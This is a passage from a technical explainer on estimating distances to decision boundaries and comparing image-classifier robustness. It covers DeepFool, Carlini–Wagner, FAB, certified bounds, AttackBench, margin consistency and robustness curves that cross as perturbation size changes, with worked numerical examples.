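At the input (0, 1) the lead is 5. The gradient of g there is (−2, −2), so w is (2, 2), with squared length 8. DeepFool moves by (5/8) · (2, 2) = (1.25, 1.25), to the point (1.25, 2.25). If g were linear, the lead there would be zero, but it is 6 − 2.5 − 5.06 = −1.56. The model now misclassifies the input, so DeepFool stops, with a perturbation of ℓ2 size 1.77.

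The step overshot because the lead falls faster as v grows. Moving back in a straight line towards the input at (0, 1) reaches the boundary at (1, 2), which is 1.41 from the input. The nearest boundary point is at about (0.55, 2.21), 1.33 from the input, so the raw DeepFool result overstates the distance by a third and the corrected result overstates it by about 6%.

*A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) describes DeepFool as effective in practice but not guaranteed to find the smallest perturbation. When DeepFool needs several steps, each starts where the last ended, and the method does nothing to bring the search back towards the original input.

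### The Carlini–Wagner penalty

Carlini and Wagner's *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) turns the constraint into a penalty. For ℓ2 perturbations, and an attack that accepts any wrong class, the search minimises

‖δ‖₂² + c · max(score margin at x + δ, −κ).

The first term keeps the perturbation small and the second pushes the score margin down. The constant c sets the balance between them, and the confidence parameter κ sets how far past the boundary the search should go.

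Suppose the score margin at distance t along some direction is 10 − 4t, so the boundary is at t = 2.5, and let κ = 0. With c = 1, the search minimises t² + 10 − 4t and stops at t = 2, where the margin is still 2, so the attack fails. With c = 2, the search reaches t = 2.5, where the penalty is zero and moving further only adds size. Every c of at least 1.25 gives the right answer in this example. In a network, however, a c that is too large can send the search towards an error that is easy to reach but far away. The attack therefore repeats the search many times, raising c after a failure and lowering it after a success, and keeps the smallest perturbation that worked.

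The confidence parameter, κ, matters when measuring distance. With κ = 2 and c = 2, the same search continues until the margin is −2, at t = 3, and overstates the distance by a fifth. *Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last Hidden Layer Activations for Adversarial Robustness* (2022) notes that the default, κ = 0, generally gives results close to the boundary on normally trained models, while higher values give results farther away.

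### The Fast Adaptive Boundary attack

*Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (Croce and Hein, 2020) proposed a search, known as FAB, that uses the same linearisation as DeepFool but repeatedly moves back towards the original input. At each step, FAB computes the nearest linearised boundary and finds the points on it closest to the current position and to the original input. Its next position is a weighted average of these two points.

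In the example above, suppose the search has reached (1, 2). The gradient of g there is (−2, −4), and the linearised boundary is the line u + 2v = 5. The point on this line closest to the original input (0, 1) is (0.6, 2.2). The model misclassifies this point, with a lead of −0.04. Its distance from the input is 1.34, which is within 1% of the true distance to the boundary.

FAB does not jump straight to such a point, because the linearisation may be poor away from the place where FAB computed it. The weight on the original input's point is

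α = d_current / (d_current + d_original), up to a fixed maximum,

where the two distances run from the current position and from the original input to the linearised boundary. Close to the boundary α is small, so FAB creeps along the boundary in short steps. Whenever it lands on an error, it records the size, moves a tenth of the way back to the original input and continues from there. It ends with a short search along the straight line between the best error and the original input, the same correction that reduced 1.77 to 1.41. To look elsewhere on the boundary, it can restart from random points.

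FAB also respects the valid range of the inputs exactly. Suppose two inputs, u and v, must stay between 0 and 1, the search is at (0.9, 0.5), and reaching the boundary requires raising 3u + 4v by 1. The shortest unrestricted step leads to (1.02, 0.66). DeepFool would clip the first value to 1, so the step would raise the sum by only 0.94 and fall short of the boundary. The nearest valid point on the boundary is (1, 0.675), and FAB's projection finds it directly.

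Croce and Hein prove that multiplying all the scores by a positive number, or adding a constant to them, does not change FAB's result. FAB has no step size to tune, and one run estimates robust accuracy at every ε, whereas PGD needs a separate run for each ε. In a test on an adversarially trained digit classifier with ℓ∞ perturbations, they found that the pull towards the original input made the search stronger than DeepFool. AutoAttack uses FAB as its minimum-norm search.

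### Distances from fixed-size attacks

An attack that takes a fixed ε can also measure distance if the tester runs it at several values of ε. Wu and colleagues double ε until the attack succeeds, then repeatedly halve the interval between the largest ε that failed and the smallest that succeeded. If the attack fails at 0.1 and 0.2, succeeds at 0.4 and 0.3, and fails at 0.25, the estimate is 0.3. The failure at 0.25 guides the search but doesn't prove that the true distance is larger than 0.25.

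This procedure was built for transferred attacks, so it measures how small a transferred perturbation can be. The attacked model's boundary may be much closer to the input than that. Minimum-norm perturbations transfer badly because they end just across the boundary of the model that produced them, and another model's boundary may lie slightly farther out.

### Upper and lower bounds

A successful attack puts an upper bound on the distance to the decision boundary, however crude the search, but the distance could still have any value after a failed attack. Carlini and Wagner demonstrated this on defensive distillation, a training method that had withstood the best earlier attacks. Their stronger attacks defeated it, although the distilled networks' boundaries had not changed.

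A lower bound requires a proof that covers every perturbation up to a certain size. One kind of proof uses a Lipschitz constant, a number L such that a quantity changes by at most L times the size of any change in the input. If L_k is such a constant for the score gap between the correct class and class k, then

boundary distance ≥ min over k ≠ y of (f_y(x) − f_k(x)) / L_k.

With a single rival class, a gap of 6 and L = 20, a perturbation must have size at least 6/20 = 0.3 to close the gap. *From Approximation to Emergence* proves this bound for any norm, and *Margin and Consistency Supervision for Calibrated and Robust Vision Models* (2026) derives a similar one from a constant that only has to hold near the input. For a linear score, the bound is exact. For a network, computing the smallest valid constant is NP-hard, so a verifier uses a larger one, which keeps the bound valid but makes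 it looser. If the verifier can only prove L = 60, the guaranteed radius falls to 0.1, even though the actual distance to the boundary is unchanged.

Other verifiers follow ranges of values through the network and lose precision in a different way. Suppose two hidden values are a = x + 1 and b = x, the score gap is a − b, and x may lie anywhere from −2 to 2. The gap is always 1, so no perturbation in this range can cause an error. A verifier that tracks only the separate ranges has a minimum of −1 for a and a maximum of 2 for b, so its lower bound on the gap is −3. This bound combines values of a and b that no single input can produce. Including impossible combinations is safe, as *From Approximation to Emergence* explains, but a verifier that left out a possible one would give a false guarantee. More precise verifiers track how the values depend on each other, which takes more computation.

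These proofs usually assume exact arithmetic, but computers round numbers. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026) corrects for this by subtracting a bound on the rounding error from the score gap. The bound covers rounding both at the input and across the surrounding ball. If rounding could shift the gap of 6 by 0.2 in total, the guaranteed radius would fall from 0.3 to 5.8/20 = 0.29.

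Randomised smoothing gives a lower bound on the distance for a smoothed classifier, which predicts the class that the original network would choose most often if Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ were added to the input. If that class has probability at least p, with p above one half, no ℓ2 perturbation smaller than σ · Φ⁻¹(p) can change the smoothed prediction, where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. With σ = 0.25 and p = 0.885, this bound is 0.25 × 1.2 = 0.3. It does not bound the distance to the original network's boundary, and it holds only with a chosen level of statistical confidence because the tester estimates p from random samples.

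Suppose a model classifies an input correctly, a proof guarantees that no perturbation of size up to 0.3 changes the classification, and an attack changes it with a perturbation of size 0.5 in the same norm. At ε = 0.2 the input is robust, because the proof covers every allowed perturbation. At ε = 0.6 it is not robust, because the successful perturbation is allowed. At ε = 0.4 its robustness is unknown. The nearest error could lie at 0.35, where the attack missed it, or at 0.5, in which case a better proof could extend the guarantee. A new attack that succeeded at 0.38 would show that the input is not robust at ε = 0.4, while a proof up to 0.4 would show that it is.

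### Counting failed searches and misclassified inputs

The two kinds of bound give two robustness curves, one above and one below the true curve. The five inputs below include the one just described (input 3), one that the model already misclassifies, and one for which every search failed.

| Input | Certified radius | Smallest successful perturbation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (misclassified) | 0 | 0 |
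| 2 | 0.1 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 0.35 | 0.9 |
| 5 | 0.45 | none found |

At ε = 0.2 the proofs cover inputs 3, 4 and 5, and the attacks have broken only input 1, so the true robust accuracy is between 60% and 80%. At ε = 0.4 it is between 20% and 60%, and at ε = 0.6 between 0% and 40%.

Input 1 is misclassified, so it should be counted with a distance of zero. A search for any change of prediction can instead return a large distance, and the model would then score as more robust because its wrong prediction is hard to change.

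Input 5 has no measured distance, but it must stay in the test set. On a curve obtained from attacks, it counts as surviving at every ε the search covered, which is consistent with treating the curve as an upper bound. Dropping it would leave four distances with a mean of 0.41 and make the model look weaker because the attack had failed. If a tester entered an arbitrary large number instead, that number would determine the mean. The median is safer because it is 0.5 here as long as input 5's distance is at least 0.5, and it remains defined if the search succeeds on more than half of the inputs. A tester should report the number of failures beside the median, since failures can come from a broken attack as well as from a robust model.

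### Comparing attacks with AttackBench

Every successful attack gives an upper bound on the distance to the decision boundary, so the smallest perturbation that any attack finds is the best estimate available. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) uses this to evaluate attacks. It runs many attacks on the same model and inputs, with a limit on the number of forward and backward passes through the network, and records the smallest distance found for each input. It then scores each attack by how close it comes to these smallest distances.

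The score, called local optimality, uses the area under the robustness curve. An input at distance d counts as correct at every ε below d, so the area equals the mean distance over all inputs. Let ρ be the clean accuracy and ε₀ the size at which the best attack has broken every input. Then

local optimality = (ρε₀ − area for this attack) / (ρε₀ − area for the best attack),

with both areas measured from 0 to ε₀. The product ρε₀ is the area that an attack would leave if it never succeeded.

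For example, suppose the smallest distances found for five inputs are 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4. The clean accuracy is 0.8 and ε₀ is 4, so ρε₀ = 3.2, and the area for the best attack is 10/5 = 2. Another attack finds distances of 0, 1, 3 and 3, and fails on the last input, which counts as 4. Its area is 11/5 = 2.2, and its local optimality is (3.2 − 2.2)/(3.2 − 2) = 0.83. An attack that always found the smallest known perturbation would score 1, and one that never succeeded would score 0. Averaging over models gives the attack's global optimality, so an attack cannot rank high just because it suits one network.

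*Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025) summarises the results for 102 attack implementations on nine networks. Only a few attacks stayed close to the best curve on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. The software implementation mattered as much as the method. APGD, the self-adjusting version of PGD that AutoAttack uses, reached an optimality of 90.9% on CIFAR-10 in one library and 26% in another. The paper attributes such differences to details like the number of restarts and the choice of loss. A tester who used the weaker implementation could report large boundary distances for an ordinary model without making any visible mistake.

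The best attack in AttackBench is a collection of attacks, so if all of them miss the same nearby error, they can all score close to 1 while overstating the distance to the decision boundary. A new attack that finds the error lowers the scores of the old ones, even though their results have not changed. The pooled distances are useful because adding attacks can only make them more accurate. Researchers also use such pools to rank defences.

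### When the score margin can stand in for distance

Distance estimates require a lot of computation. With 100 iterations and no restarts, FAB needs about 200 forward passes and 100 backward passes for each input, while the score margin needs one forward pass. Ngnawé and colleagues studied when the score margin can replace the distance estimate. They use the gap between the two highest scores and the distance to any change of prediction, so their method works without knowing the correct class. For correctly classified inputs, these quantities match the score margin and boundary distance used here.

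They call a model margin-consistent if its score margins put all inputs in the same order as its distances:

distance(x₁) ≤ distance(x₂) exactly when margin(x₁) ≤ margin(x₂).

The two quantities need not be proportional. For example, three inputs at distances 1, 2 and 3 with margins 0.5, 4 and 4.5 satisfy the condition. An engineer can find the inputs with a distance of at most 2 by selecting those with a margin of at most 4. If the first two margins were exchanged, no threshold could select the input at distance 1 without also selecting the one at distance 2, which would have the smaller margin. Ngnawé and colleagues prove in general that a score-margin threshold separating fragile from robust inputs exists for every ε if and only if the model is margin-consistent.

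#### Why the two orders might agree

A typical network computes features from the input and then applies a linear layer to them. In feature space, the exact distance to the boundary between two classes is therefore the gap between their scores divided by the norm of the difference between their weight vectors. If this norm is the same for every pair of classes, the score margin is a fixed multiple of the distance to the nearest boundary in feature space. If the earlier layers also stretch distances towards the boundary by the same factor everywhere, the score margin is a fixed multiple of the boundary distance in input space too.

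Ngnawé and colleagues offer this uniform stretching as a hypothesis. In support, they found that input distances correlated with feature distances, and feature distances with score margins. A Lipschitz constant alone does not guarantee uniform stretching. With L = 10, inputs at distances 0.1 and 0.2 from the boundary can have margins of up to 1 and 2, so the nearer input could have a margin of 0.9 and the farther one a margin of 0.3.

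#### The experiments and the models that fail

Ngnawé and colleagues tested 19 adversarially trained networks on CIFAR-10 and 13 on CIFAR-100, using FAB to estimate distances in the ℓ∞ norm. They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, which is the share of input pairs that have the same order under both quantities, minus the share that have opposite orders. Without ties, a τ of 0.8 means that 90% of pairs have the same order.

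On CIFAR-100, τ ranged from 0.74 to 0.85. On CIFAR-10, 17 of the 19 networks had values from 0.68 to 0.82. The other two, one from Ding and colleagues and one from Xu and colleagues, had values of 0.28 and 0.43, so their score margins ordered only about 64% and 72% of pairs correctly.

Suppose an engineer sets the threshold just high enough to catch 95% of the pictures whose distance is at most 8/255. This threshold also flags 13% of the robust pictures in the best CIFAR-10 network, but about 83% in the two inconsistent networks, which makes the alarm almost useless for those two.

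Robust accuracy did not reveal this failure, since the network from Xu and colleagues had a robust accuracy of 63.89%, among the highest in the study. The training method alone does not explain the failure. Both inconsistent networks came from methods that try to enlarge boundary distances directly, but so did a network that Ding and colleagues trained for ℓ2 perturbations, which reached a τ of 0.66. Unequal class weights are not the main cause either, since replacing the score margin with the exact feature distance raised the two networks' τ values only to 0.32 and 0.45.

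The features of these networks still contained much of the missing information. Ngnawé and colleagues trained a small network to use these features to predict each input's distance to the decision boundary, using 5,000 examples with known estimates. Its predictions raised τ to 0.57 and 0.62. The false-alarm rate fell from 83% to 51% for one network and 33% for the other.

For a consistent network, score margins can also reduce the computation needed for testing. The tester attacks 500 randomly chosen pictures, finds the score-margin threshold that best reproduces their robust accuracy, and counts how many pictures in the full test set are classified correctly with a margin above it. The resulting estimates of robust accuracy were accurate for the consistent networks and poor for the other two.

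The consistency check still requires a working attack, because the tester has to compare the score margins with measured distances. It also covers only ordinary test pictures. The perturbed pictures produced by FAB had very small score margins and would have been flagged, but FAB is designed to stop at the boundary. An attacker could push a picture further into the wrong class until its margin was large enough to avoid being flagged, as the Carlini–Wagner confidence parameter allows. Ngnawé and colleagues leave such attacks to later work.

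#### Later evidence

*When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (2026) supports using the score margin to find fragile inputs, though under easier conditions. It examined 84 trained models, 48 convolutional networks and 36 transformers. The pictures whose predictions changed under perturbation mostly had small margins. Once the margin was known, adding measurements of how the scores moved barely helped to tell correct predictions from wrong ones. The area under the detection curve, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect detection, rose by 0.003.

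In the convolutional networks, how far a picture's scores moved was almost uncorrelated with its margin (−0.02). The margin therefore indicates how much the scores can change before the prediction does, but very little about how much a perturbation will change them. Boundary distance depends on both, so *Margin and Consistency Supervision for Calibrated and Robust Vision Models* trains networks to have both large margins and stable outputs. However, it measures stability as the average change under sampled perturbations, while its bound on the distance depends on the largest change in any direction. A network can be stable on average and still have one direction in which its scores fall quickly.

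### Why score margins do not compare models

Two models' scores would not be comparable even if both models had perfect margin consistency, because each model's scores have their own scale. For each network they tested, Ngnawé and colleagues report the score margin below which 95% of the fragile pictures fall at ε = 8/255. On CIFAR-10 this threshold ranged from 1.20 to 11.04. Both extremes come from ResNet-18 networks with high margin consistency (τ of 0.82 and 0.75). A picture with a score margin of 5 would count as robust in the first network and as fragile in the second. The second network also has the lower robust accuracy, at 36.91% against 51.06%.

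To compare models by score margin, a tester would have to convert each model's scores into distances, which requires attacking that model. Score margins can then reduce the number of pictures to attack, but they cannot replace the attacks.

### What the nearest distance leaves out

The boundary distance describes only the nearest error. Two inputs can have the same distance even if one has a single narrow region of errors nearby and the other has errors in many directions. This difference does not affect robust accuracy, because a worst-case attacker needs only one direction, but it matters for perturbations that an attacker cannot aim precisely and for understanding how to repair the model.

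Paiton and colleagues measured this wider neighbourhood. For each picture, they searched for the smallest ℓ2 perturbation that caused an error, then repeatedly for the smallest one at right angles to all those already found, up to 50 directions. The search resembled the Carlini–Wagner attack and penalised the size of the perturbation, with a weight they adjusted by repeated trials.

They give accuracies at several perturbation sizes for a normally trained network and an adversarially trained one. Dividing each accuracy by the network's clean accuracy gives how many of the 100 test pictures, all correctly classified at first, an error of that size or smaller affects along each direction.

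| Network | ℓ2 size | Nearest direction | Second direction | Tenth direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normally trained | 0.1 | 46 | 34 | 12 |
| Normally trained | 0.25 | 98 | 95 | 89 |
| Adversarially trained | 0.25 | 12 | 2 | 0 |
| Adversarially trained | 0.5 | 28 | 7 | 4 |
| Adversarially trained | 1 | 60 | 40 | 19 |

In the normally trained network, at size 0.25, the tenth direction is almost as dangerous as the nearest, so blocking only the nearest would hardly help. The nearest direction stands out more in the adversarially trained network, where at size 0.5 it affects 28 pictures, four times as many as the second. Comparing the networks only by the nearest distance understates how much adversarial training has reduced the number of dangerous directions at these sizes.

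Paiton and colleagues also sampled random directions between the ones they had found. The boundary distance rose slowly and smoothly as they added directions, which is evidence against errors occupying isolated pockets or sharp spikes. But they kept only boundary points with valid pixel values, which covered as few as 40% of the sampled directions for the normally trained network and 60% for the other. The measured distances therefore leave out many directions in which the boundary was too far to reach within the valid range.

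A single distance also does not capture the boundary's curvature. Adversarial training made the boundaries flatter as well as more distant. They curved most in the directions that the search had selected and much less in random ones, so a test along random directions would make the boundary look flatter than it is where attacks succeed. Curvature also affects the measurement, because a linearised step is more accurate when the boundary is flat. The same search may therefore overstate the distance more for one model than for another.

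Equal distances can also correspond to very different changes in what a person sees. Paiton and colleagues give examples of perturbed pictures that the adversarially trained network misclassified. A picture of a ship with a perturbation of size 1.12 could pass for a car at first glance, but a picture of a horse with a larger perturbation, of size 1.2, still clearly showed a horse.

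## Rankings that change with the perturbation size

The robustness curve plots robust accuracy against the perturbation size ε. It starts at the clean accuracy, drops at each input's distance to the decision boundary, and never rises. If two models' curves cross, which model is more robust depends on ε.

Göpfert and colleagues proposed these curves as an alternative to reporting accuracy at a single ε. They plot the share of errors, so their curves rise as ε grows, while the ones here fall. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), a guide to testing defences, advises extending the curve until accuracy reaches 0%. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2019) used curves to compare 16 defences under 15 attacks, but most researchers used only a few values of ε. Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert (2020), in *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective*, counted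 22 papers on adversarial robustness at three leading conferences in 2019 and 2020. Twelve gave results for a single ε, and only five covered a wide range.

### Two models whose curves cross

Suppose models A and B have these boundary distances on the same ten inputs:

| Input | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0 | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.70 |
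| Model B | 0 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 1.20 | 1.40 |

A misclassifies one input without any perturbation, and its other distances lie close together. B misclassifies two, and its other distances are spread widely. Counting the distances above each ε gives their robust accuracies:

| ε | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 80% |
| 0.25 | 90% | 60% |
| 0.50 | 40% | 50% |
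| 0.75 | 0% | 40% |

Model A has the higher robust accuracy at every ε below 0.45. The models tie at 50% from 0.45 until ε reaches 0.50, when A fails on another input and B takes the lead. B stays ahead until it fails on its last remaining input at 1.40. An engineer who expects perturbations of size 0.25 should choose A, and one who expects 0.75 should choose B.

### The area under the curve

The area under the curve summarises it in one number. This area equals the mean boundary distance, because each input counts as correct up to its own distance. A's distances add up to 4.5 and B's to 5.7, so the areas are 0.45 and 0.57, and B ranks first.

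B is much weaker against small perturbations, but this average does not show it because three inputs with distances of 1.00 or more contribute 3.6 of B's total of 5.7. Doubling B's largest distance to 2.80 would raise its mean to 0.71 but leave its robust accuracy unchanged at every ε below 1.40. The median is less sensitive to extreme distances, but it is nearly the same for both models, at 0.475 for A and 0.50 for B. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* recommends the mean or the median distance as the most useful single number when an attack has no size limit.

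If the tester stops the curve at some largest size E, every distance above E counts as E, and the order of the areas can change:

| Largest ε included | Area for A | Area for B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.32 |
| 0.80 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| 1.40 | 0.45 | 0.57 |

A has the larger area for every limit below 0.80, and B for every limit above it. A's area stays larger well past ε = 0.50, where B's robust accuracy overtakes A's, because the area also includes the smaller perturbation sizes, at which A has the higher robust accuracy.

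Kunhardt, Deza and Poggio (2021), in *The Effects of Image Distribution and Task on Adversarial Robustness*, make the range part of their measure. For a curve f(ε) and an interval from ε₀ to ε₁, they define

R = (area under f from ε₀ to ε₁) / (f(ε₀) · (ε₁ − ε₀)).

Dividing by the starting accuracy f(ε₀) lets them compare models on tasks of different difficulty, here recognising objects in CIFAR-10 and handwritten digits in MNIST. They found the CIFAR-10 models less robust. They used the interval from 0 to 0.3 because most undefended classifiers fail at 0.3, and they call this choice experimental.

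The division used to calculate R can itself reverse a ranking. Between 0 and 0.70, A has a larger area than B (0.45 against 0.41), but B has a higher R, because 0.41/(0.8 × 0.7) = 0.73 and 0.45/(0.9 × 0.7) = 0.71. A classifier that always answers "cat" has the highest possible R, because its accuracy never falls. Kunhardt and colleagues also warn that R can mislead when comparing tasks with different numbers of classes, because guessing gives a different accuracy on each.

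### Crossings at any chosen sizes

The ranking of two classifiers can reverse any number of times as the perturbation size increases. Risse and colleagues prove that for any two finite sets of positive perturbation sizes with no size in common, there are data and two classifiers such that one makes fewer errors at every size in the first set and the other makes fewer at every size in the second.

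Their proof places the inputs on a line. Suppose the first classifier should lead at ε = 1 and 3, and the second at ε = 2 and 4. The first classifier, called "left", predicts class 1 for every number from −4 upwards, and the second, called "right", does so from 4 upwards. There are seven inputs:

- four of class 0, two at −5.5 and two at −7.5;
- three of class 1, one at 4.5 and two at 6.5.

Both classifiers label all seven inputs correctly. The class-0 inputs lie 1.5 and 3.5 from the left boundary but more than 9 from the right one. The class-1 inputs lie 0.5 and 2.5 from the right boundary but more than 8 from the left one. For perturbations of size up to 4, the left classifier can therefore fail only on class 0, and the right classifier only on class 1.

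| ε | Correct, left classifier | Correct, right classifier |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 of 7 | 6 of 7 |
| 2 | 5 of 7 | 6 of 7 |
| 3 | 5 of 7 | 4 of 7 |
| 4 | 3 of 7 | 4 of 7 |

Moving the class-0 inputs changes only the left classifier's curve in this range, and moving the class-1 inputs changes only the right one's, so each drop can be placed at whatever perturbation size is needed. After a first drop of one input, every further drop of two inputs reverses the ranking. Adding more inputs farther out gives more crossings. The theorem means that however many sizes are tested, the results don't guarantee the ranking at the sizes between them. It doesn't show how often the curves of trained networks cross.

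Risse and colleagues found several changes in ranking among small four-layer networks on CIFAR-10 as the perturbation size grows. The table gives robust accuracy in the ℓ∞ norm, converted from the errors they report. One training method lowers a provable bound on the worst-case loss, and two others add a penalty that pushes the decision boundary away from the training inputs.

| Training method | ε = 1/255 | ε = 4/255 | ε = 8/255 |
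|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 40% | 1% | 0% |
| Adversarial | 62% | 32% | 8% |
| Provable bound | 57% | 43% | 27% |
| Margin penalty and adversarial | 58% | 37% | 16% |
| Margin penalty for ℓ1 and ℓ∞ | 46% | 26% | 9% |

Of the four robust training methods, adversarial training ranks first at a perturbation size of 1/255, third at 4/255 and last at 8/255. It is last by only one percentage point, but it falls behind the provable method by far too much to be explained by chance in the choice of test images.

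#### Crossings that depend on the norm

Two curves can cross in one norm but not in another, even for linear classifiers. Risse and colleagues show this with a drawing of two linear boundaries whose curves cross in ℓ2 but not in ℓ∞. The effect already appears with two inputs, (1.2, 0.8) and (3, 0), that both belong to the positive class. Let classifier P have the score u + v, the sum of the two coordinates, and classifier Q the score u, the first coordinate alone. The linear formula gives these distances:

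| Input | P in ℓ∞ | Q in ℓ∞ | P in ℓ2 | Q in ℓ2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1.2, 0.8) | 1.00 | 1.20 | 1.41 | 1.20 |
| (3, 0) | 1.50 | 3.00 | 2.12 | 3.00 |

In ℓ∞, Q's boundary is farther than P's from both inputs, so Q's accuracy is never lower than P's. In ℓ2, P classifies both inputs correctly at ε = 1.3 and Q only one, but at ε = 2.5 Q still classifies one correctly and P neither. Switching from ℓ∞ to ℓ2 stretches P's accuracy curve along the ε axis by a factor of 1.41 and leaves Q's unchanged, so part of P's curve rises above Q's.

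### How training at one ε shapes the curve

Adversarial training usually fixes a perturbation size ε in advance and trains the network on the most harmful perturbations of that size that an attack can find. Ding, Sharma and colleagues (2018) explain in *MMA Training* why this can move the boundary away from some inputs but not others.

Suppose an input's score margin at distance t along its most harmful direction is 2 − 2t, so the boundary is at t = 1. Training at ε = 2 is meant to raise the margin at t = 2, where it is −2. A training step might change the margin to 0.4 − 0.5t. The margin at t = 2 rises to −0.6, which improves the training objective, but the boundary moves closer to the input, from t = 1 to t = 0.8.

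If training uses ε = 0.5 instead, the network already classifies the perturbed input correctly, with a margin of 1. If training raises that worst margin to 1.5, an attacker needs a perturbation larger than 0.5 to bring the margin down to 1, and a still larger one to reach the boundary. Ding and colleagues prove that, in general, training at an ε below an input's boundary distance increases a lower bound on that distance, while training at an ε above it only increases an upper bound. When ε equals the distance, training increases the distance itself.

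They therefore proposed max-margin adversarial (MMA) training, which chooses a separate ε for each input. It aims to minimise

Σ max(0, d_max − boundary distance) + β · Σ classification loss,

where the first sum covers the correctly classified training inputs and the second covers the others. For each correct input, the method searches for the smallest harmful perturbation and trains the network on the result. It repeats the search as the network changes, and stops pushing once the distance exceeds d_max.

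Ding and colleagues compared the two approaches by tracking the ℓ2 distances of 500 CIFAR-10 training pictures to the decision boundary. After training at a fixed ε of 2.5, 37.8% of the pictures were still within 0.05, while some others had moved beyond 2.5. After MMA training, only 20.4% were within 0.05. Training at a large fixed ε produced distances more like model B's, with many fragile inputs and a few very robust ones.

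The table below gives some of their ℓ∞ results on CIFAR-10, in per cent. The number after "PGD" is the fixed training ε, and the number after "MMA" is d_max, both in units of 1/255. TRADES, another form of adversarial training, treats accuracy and stability as separate goals.

| Model | Clean | 4/255 | 8/255 | 12/255 | 16/255 | 24/255 | 32/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD-8 | 85.14 | 67.73 | 46.47 | 26.63 | 12.33 | 1.56 | 0.22 |
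| PGD-16 | 68.86 | 57.99 | 46.09 | 33.64 | 22.73 | 7.01 | 1.54 |
| PGD-24 | 10.90 | 10.60 | 10.34 | 10.11 | 10.00 | 9.69 | 8.68 |
| MMA-32 | 84.36 | 64.82 | 47.18 | 31.49 | 18.91 | 4.77 | 0.81 |
| TRADES | 84.92 | 70.96 | 52.92 | 33.04 | 18.23 | 3.57 | 0.69 |

PGD-8 is 16 points more accurate than PGD-16 on clean images but 10 points less accurate at 16/255, and their curves cross just above 8/255. TRADES is more accurate than MMA-32 up to 12/255 and less accurate from 16/255 on. At 24/255 and above, PGD-24 has the highest accuracy of the five models, but only because its training failed. It gets about 10% right at almost every perturbation size, as a model that always gave the same answer would. Training succeeded when Ding and colleagues raised the training ε gradually from zero to 24/255.

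The ranking by average accuracy over this range also depends on whether the average includes clean accuracy. Over clean accuracy and eight perturbation sizes, MMA-32 averages 29.39% and PGD-16 averages 28.28%. Over the perturbation sizes alone, PGD-16 has the higher average, 23.21% compared with 22.51% for MMA-32. Ding and colleagues recommend MMA training when the size of the attack is unknown, but TRADES has a higher average than MMA-32 with or without clean accuracy.

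*Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020), which introduced AutoAttack, reports a later test of a network by Ding and colleagues with the same clean accuracy as MMA-32. Under one of the paper's attacks, the network's accuracy at 8/255 was 41.74%, which is 5.4 points below the table's figure for MMA-32. MMA-32's lead of 0.7 points over PGD-8 at that size is therefore not reliable.

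Other work finds similar effects of the training ε. Risse and colleagues saw the slope of the curve change near the training ε in networks for MNIST and for Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of clothing images. They suggest that training may have moved the decision boundaries just beyond that ε. In *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026), a Fashion-MNIST model trained at ε = 0.2 stayed substantially robust at larger sizes, but in general robustness at one size did not carry over to another. The training ε can also affect the start of the curve, where inputs are unperturbed. *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026) reports slightly lower test accuracy after training at 8/255 than at 4/255.

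### Thirty defences at many perturbation sizes

Scionis and colleagues measured how much rankings of published defences change with ε. They tested 20 robust networks for CIFAR-10 and 10 for ImageNet on 1,000 images each. They measured perturbations in four ways: ℓ2, ℓ∞, ℓ1, and ℓ0, which counts the changed values.

To estimate the curves, Scionis and colleagues combined seven minimum-norm attacks, some with random restarts or with searches aimed at particular wrong classes. Running them all would take too long, so they built smaller sets of attacks with limits of 4,000, 8,000 and 12,000 queries per image, where a query is one forward or backward pass. The procedure starts with no attacks and, at each step, gives more queries to whichever attack moves the estimated curves furthest towards the best known ones per added query, as measured by the optimality score from AttackBench. They chose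 the sets on 17 networks and checked them on the other 13.

At 12,000 queries, the sets matched or beat AutoAttack's optimality score on all 13 held-out networks in ℓ1, 12 in ℓ2 and 10 in ℓ∞. AutoAttack does not produce a full curve, so the researchers ran it at ten sizes for each network and drew straight lines between the results. At the usual ℓ∞ sizes, AutoAttack was stronger by 0.2 points on average. All the attacks in the pool follow gradients, so the results are unreliable for defences that hide or lack useful gradients.

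The researchers then ranked the networks by robust accuracy under AutoAttack at ten values of ε. In ℓ2 on CIFAR-10, 17 of the 20 networks moved by at least five places across the range. In ℓ∞ on ImageNet, all 10 networks moved by at least two places. Both counts cover the whole range, including small values of ε, where clean accuracy largely determines the ranking.

A move of several places can also correspond to a small difference in accuracy. At the usual ℓ2 perturbation size of 0.5, the networks ranked ninth and thirteenth on CIFAR-10 had AutoAttack accuracies of 65.8% and 64.2%, a difference of 16 images out of 1,000. A network can therefore move up four places if its accuracy falls slightly more slowly at larger ε.

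### The Defense Optimality Index

To rank defences without choosing a reference ε, Scionis and colleagues compare each curve with an imaginary best defence. For every input, they take the largest boundary distance that any network in the pool achieves. The curve of these distances is called the defence frontier, and the Defense Optimality Index of a model f is

DOI(f) = area under f's curve / area under the defence frontier.

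Both areas are measured from a perturbation size of zero to the size at which the frontier reaches 0%. For models A and B, the largest distances on the ten inputs add up to 6.5, so the area under the frontier is 6.5/10 = 0.65. A's index is 0.45/0.65 = 0.69 and B's is 0.57/0.65 = 0.88.

The index and the customary ε often give different rankings. The table shows five cases, with attacks limited to 12,000 queries and the index in per cent. In the labels, C marks CIFAR-10 networks and I marks the one ImageNet network.

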